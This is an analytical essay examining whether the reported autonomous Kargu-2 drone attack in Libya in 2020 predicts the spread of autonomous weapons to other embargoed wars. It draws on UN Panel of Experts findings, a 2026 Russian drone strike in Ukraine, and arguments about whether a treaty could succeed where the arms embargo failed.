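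People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether an autonomous weapon was used in Libya, because definitions differ. If a GNA operator set a Kargu-2 to hit any vehicle on a stretch of road, the attack was autonomous by the Red Cross definition but probably not quite by UNIDIR's standard. Borsari's test gives no clear answer, since a person would have chosen the area and the type of target, but software that sorts camera images on a crowded road is less predictable than a radar receiver.

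The Red Cross definition suits the argument about Libya best, because the campaigners worry about who picks the target, however simple the machine is. But the Harpy also meets this definition, which means autonomous weapons were already decades old by 2020, and the GNA's side had a Harpy as well as the Kargu-2.

An autonomous Kargu-2 attack would still have differed from an attack by the radar-seeking Harpy in its choice of target. Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but image software might mistake the child for a soldier. Nasu also distinguishes the Kargu-2 from the Harpy because the Kargu-2 is designed for use against people.

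STM has since weakened that contrast. In another July 2025 announcement, STM (2025) presented a Kargu that, like the Harpy, homes in on radio signals, including those from the handheld controllers of enemy drone pilots. In a field test, the drone located a pilot's position and then dived "under operator control", although Güleryüz called the weapon "fully autonomous" in the same press release. Unlike a radar signal, which usually comes from military equipment, a handheld controller's signal leads the drone to the person holding it.

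## Whether the case predicts spread to other embargoed wars

Even if somebody in Libya did set a Kargu-2 to choose its own target, that attack supports a forecast about other wars only if the conditions that allowed it exist elsewhere. The most important condition is how the drone reached the people who launched it.

### A state behind the drone

Turkey, which has a modern arms industry, gave the GNA much more than drones. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, Turkish frigates and missiles protected the ports and airports where Turkey's cargo landed, Turkish advisers helped the GNA's commanders plan operations, and Turkish crews intercepted enemy signals. The GNA also had money. The Panel found images of three internal letters from 2019 about payments to the Turkish arms group SSTEK. The largest payment in the letters was for 169.9 million euros.

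A rebel group with no foreign patron has none of these advantages, so the case is no evidence that rebels can get such drones without help. It does show that a sponsor can bring them into an embargoed war, and rebels can have sponsors too. Russia and the United Arab Emirates sent fighter aircraft to support Haftar, who was fighting the recognised government. Nothing in the Panel's account suggests that the embargo would have stopped either state from sending an autonomous drone.

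Judging from Libya, a side in an embargoed war will probably get autonomous weapons if the state backing it has them and doesn't much mind being named by a UN panel. One case can't show how often those conditions will occur together.

### What else got through

The Panel lists breaches of the embargo in separate tables for the GNA's forces, for Haftar's forces, and for weapons whose suppliers and users it could not identify. Leaving out training, the tables have 18, 27 and 2 lines of equipment, or 47 in all. One line records Wing Loong II combat drones leaving Libya for an airbase in Egypt, so 46 concern equipment bound for Libya. Three of those are loitering munitions:

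| Loitering munition | Identified | Side | Supplier named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israeli-made) | 6 April 2020 | GNA | None |
| Warmate (Polish-made) | 14 April 2020 | Unknown | None |
| Kargu-2 (Turkish-made) | 27 May 2020 | GNA | Turkey |

Each line covers one type of equipment, whatever the quantity. One line covers four frigates and another an unstated number of Kargu-2s, so the number of lines is little guide to how many drones there were. The other 43 lines list the equipment that arrived alongside the drones, including howitzers, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles, and MiG-29 and Mirage fighters.

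The Kargu-2's delivery to Libya does not show that autonomous weapons are better than others at getting past embargoes. If autonomy had helped, the embargo would probably have worked better against weapons without it, but it worked badly against nearly all weapons. An embargo that lets in a frigate will also let in a small drone, whether or not the drone can choose a target.

Someone who accepts this can still reply that Libya in 2020 was an unusually brazen case, and that small, cheap drones would get past even an embargo that states took seriously. The tables give this reply some support. The Panel named a responsible party for every warship and crewed aircraft, but for only one of the three loitering munitions, and it named nobody for some mortar bombs and rifle ammunition. But it also named nobody for a 155mm howitzer, and three drones are too few to show a pattern. The tables also omit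 anything the Panel missed, so there may have been more small drones than they list.

A supplier could get around an embargo by shipping drones that need an operator, then sending the code for choosing targets later as a file. An inspector who opened the crate would see an ordinary camera drone. This method would be specific to autonomous weapons, since frigates and howitzers have no real equivalent. But Libya provides no known example of it, because the Panel did not say who had programmed the Kargu-2s or where.

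### Capture, resale and parts

Fighters can also get advanced weapons by capturing them. When Haftar's forces left the Watiyah air base in May 2020, GNA forces captured one of their Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems nearly intact. According to the Panel, an armed group took it to Zuwarah. After the group negotiated with the GNA and a foreign state, the system went to a Tripoli airport under Turkish protection to prevent accidental use. The United States later acquired it for study and flew it out of Libya, which the Panel counted as another breach of the embargo.

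A militia got hold of a sophisticated weapon, but only briefly, and the Panel doesn't report that the militia fired it. A captured Kargu-2 would attract less attention and need a smaller crew. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so a captured stock runs out quickly unless somebody can make more.

Alwasat's *تحذير أممي من «الأسلحة الشبحية» في ليبيا* reports that in June 2026, some fifteen years after the 2011 war, the UN again warned about weapons looted in Libya spreading to other African countries. That history is a good reason to worry about any durable weapon that enters Libya, such as a rifle, but it is weaker evidence about a single-use drone.

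Groups that control territory in Libya also help move weapons out of the country. Alwasat's *UN Panel of Experts Reveals Transport of Mercenaries from Colombia and Syria* (2026) describes a draft of the Panel's latest report, in which the experts say armed groups in eastern and southern Libya moved weapons, equipment and fuel to Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. Middle East Eye's *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms* names Subul al-Salam, a militia affiliated with Haftar, as one of the groups involved.

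This traffic is the best evidence for the idea that weapons entering one embargoed war will reach another. The same smugglers could carry a case of drones. But both articles describe the weapons only in general terms, and neither is evidence that a Kargu-2 or anything like it crossed the border.

Finally, fighters can assemble weapons from commercial parts. In its table of unidentified suppliers, the Panel lists a Mugin 4450, a Chinese unmanned aircraft, as commercially available. Turning such an aircraft into a weapon that recognised its own targets would have been a serious engineering project in 2020, but evidence from Ukraine suggests that it has become easier.

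### The drones in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think one of the drones chose its own target. That drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. Inside it, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

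They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it approaches, its software searches for a type of object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and selects one to hit.

The investigators belong to one side of the war. The reporters saw and photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. Even so, this is far better evidence than anyone has published about Libya. The missing antenna alone doesn't rule out an operator, because both sides in Ukraine steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which needs no radio. But Meduza mentions no cable, and an operator steering the drone would have had little need for terrain images to keep it on course. Someone could in principle have loaded a picture of one particular tank beforehand,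 but code for recognising kinds of target makes that less likely.

Ukraine is under no UN arms embargo, so the attack is not an example of what the forecast predicts, but it suggests where autonomous weapons for an embargoed war could come from. Russia has already been a sponsor in Libya. The Panel estimated that about 2,000 fighters from the Russian private military company Wagner were there in mid-2020, operating Russian jets and air defences. If its experiments in Zaporizhzhia succeed, Russia will have both the weapon and an established way to get it to Haftar.

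Ukraine is also developing such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Ukrainian drones have also reached Libya, though Ukraine used them itself rather than supplying them to a Libyan side. Arab News' *Libyan army vows retaliation after 2 naval officers die of wounds* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian warship at the Benghazi naval base. The report does not suggest that the drones chose the ship themselves.

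The minicomputer is the more worrying discovery if the concern is rebels without a sponsor. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's device is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the recognition software was unencrypted. Some of the drones failed to explode, so anyone who found one might be able to copy the program as well as study it.

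That makes a home-made autonomous weapon plausible, but it doesn't show that a rebel group has built one. Russia has aircraft factories, engineers and a war in which to test each version. A group starting from a salvaged computer would still have to fit the software to its own aircraft and retrain it if its targets looked different. A few capable people might be able to build a crude weapon, particularly if they did not care much what it hit.

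### Embargoed wars since 2020

Libya remains under embargo, although the Security Council has added an exemption for technical assistance and training to help reunify the security forces, according to UNSMIL, the UN mission there. Drones have still multiplied in the country. Binnie reports in *Libyan factions building matching UAV bunkers* that the Panel's 2026 report describes "identical" underground drone facilities at two bases in the west and one of Haftar's bases in the east. Each main area could hold 12 or 13 aircraft. The Panel said the designs were for Turkish Bayraktars but did not name the state building the facilities.

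Libya Security Monitor's *Satellite images show at least three drones at al-Khadim airbase* carries a Reuters investigation of Haftar's base. Experts identified two of the aircraft as probable Bayraktar TB2s, partly from ground-control units visible beside them, and the third appeared to be Chinese-made. Reuters could not determine who had supplied them. The control units are evidence that human operators flew the aircraft remotely. In August 2026, drone strikes set a major Libyan oil refinery on fire, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which does not identify the drones.

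The UN embargo in Sudan covers only Darfur. In a June 2026 speech, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May. He also mentioned the growing use of drones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a UN embargo covers armed groups but not the government. Space War published the news agency AFP's report of the speech as *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*.

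Türk was calling for rules on autonomous weapons and said of them, "This reality is now upon us." In AFP's account, he gives no type or supplier for the drones in Sudan and Congo, and does not say that they attacked without operators. A listener could easily suppose from the context that these drones were choosing their own targets, but that would be an assumption.

| War | UN arms embargo | Weapon | Supplier | Autonomous targeting |
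|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Whole country | Kargu-2 | Turkey | Reported by the Panel, without published proof |
| Libya, 2026 | Whole country | Probable Bayraktar TB2s and a Chinese-made drone | Undetermined | Not reported; control units suggest operators |
| Sudan, 2026 | Darfur only | Drones, some of them long-range | Not named | Assumed at most |
| DR Congo, 2026 | Armed groups only | Drones | Not named | Assumed at most |
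| Ukraine, 2026 | None | Molniya drone with a minicomputer | Russia's own forces | Reported from physical evidence |

The forecast has held up well for armed drones in general, but more than five years after the fighting around Tripoli, nothing in these accounts confirms that autonomous ones have spread through embargoed wars. This is only weak evidence against a quick spread, because investigators in Darfur or eastern Congo would have the same difficulty as the Panel in telling an autonomous attack from a supervised one, and probably less access to wreckage. The main fighting in Libya also stopped in 2020, which reduced the demand for new weapons there.

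The best-evidenced case comes from a war between two states with large armies and drone industries. This fits Human Rights Watch's 2021 prediction of an arms race among states, followed by a spillover to less scrupulous groups, better than it fits a forecast based on Libya. Only the arms race has visibly begun. UNIDIR's commentary predicted that the first users would care little about whom their imperfect weapons hurt, which fits the attack on the petrol station. It was less accurate in predicting that the leading military powers would hold back.

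### Whether a treaty would hold where the embargo failed

The embargo already binds every member of the UN, and states broke it for years. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined, so it is reasonable to doubt that it would succeed where the embargo failed.

Whether the Libyan case predicts spread to other embargoed wars depends on why the embargo failed. The Panel's main explanation is that the states breaking it controlled their entire supply chains, so there was no independent dealer or shipper to pressure. Enforcement worked better against private cargo. In September 2020 a German frigate in the EU's naval operation boarded a tanker carrying jet fuel to Benghazi, and Greece seized the fuel. Malta seized 141 vehicles meant for Haftar's forces. But private carriers adapt. One Ilyushin cargo plane had three operators and three national registrations in eighteen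 months.

Inspectors can find suspect cargo and still release it. In July 2025 the EU operation stopped the container ship *Aya 1* and took it to a Greek port, where inspectors found 240 pickup trucks, 86 of them armoured, but let the ship go. Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026) reports that the EU cited exemptions to the embargo, but that the Panel found nobody had approved one. Some of the trucks went to a militia that the UN accuses of abusing detainees. According to Il Foglio, Greece feared offending Haftar, who could let more migrants leave for Crete.

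Supporters of a treaty can reply that its members would promise not to make, sell or use the banned weapons anywhere, so it would not depend on intercepting drones on their way to Tripoli. Members would also make this promise before a particular war gave them a reason to break it, whereas an embargo usually comes after outside states have chosen sides.

The Panel's report contains some evidence that stopping arms at the source can work. In June 2019 a private military team working for Haftar planned to buy surplus military helicopters from Jordan, but Jordanian authorities learned of parts of the plan and suspended the auction. The team quickly found other helicopters in South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Haftar was unimpressed with them and threatened the managers, and twenty of the team fled to Malta by boat. Jordan's refusal helped wreck the operation, though it did not keep every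 aircraft out of Libya. The Panel also held Jordan responsible for armoured vehicles that reached Haftar's forces, so a government that refuses one sale may allow another.

Makers also keep records. The Panel traced a batch of mortar bombs to the United Arab Emirates because the manufacturer, Krusik, confirmed selling them there. A treaty requiring companies to keep and disclose such records for autonomous weapons would have helped trace the Harpy and the Warmate.

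The same tables show that Haftar's side had Russian-type PMN-2 anti-personnel mines, which the Panel linked to a Russian private military company. Russia never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to make, transfer or use such mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem of states staying outside from the start, since Russia, Turkey and several other makers of military drones resist binding rules. Joining would also require them to give up the weapons themselves, whereas the embargo requires them to give up only one customer. According to Global Sanctions, the Panel most recently found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey in breach of the embargo, so the exporters whose cooperation matters are not all great powers.

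Parts are even harder to control. Nvidia's minicomputer has many civilian uses, so no treaty is likely to ban it, and it ended up in Russian drones despite being kept off the Russian market. A treaty could constrain a company such as STM, which has a factory, a brochure and export customers, much more easily than a workshop that buys the minicomputer second-hand.

STM's behaviour gives a little support to both sides. The company retreated from advertising autonomy after the Panel's report, which suggests that an exporter cares about its reputation, but the retreat was temporary. A treaty might have made the retreat last longer, at least among customers whose governments had joined, but STM would still have been free to sell to the rest.
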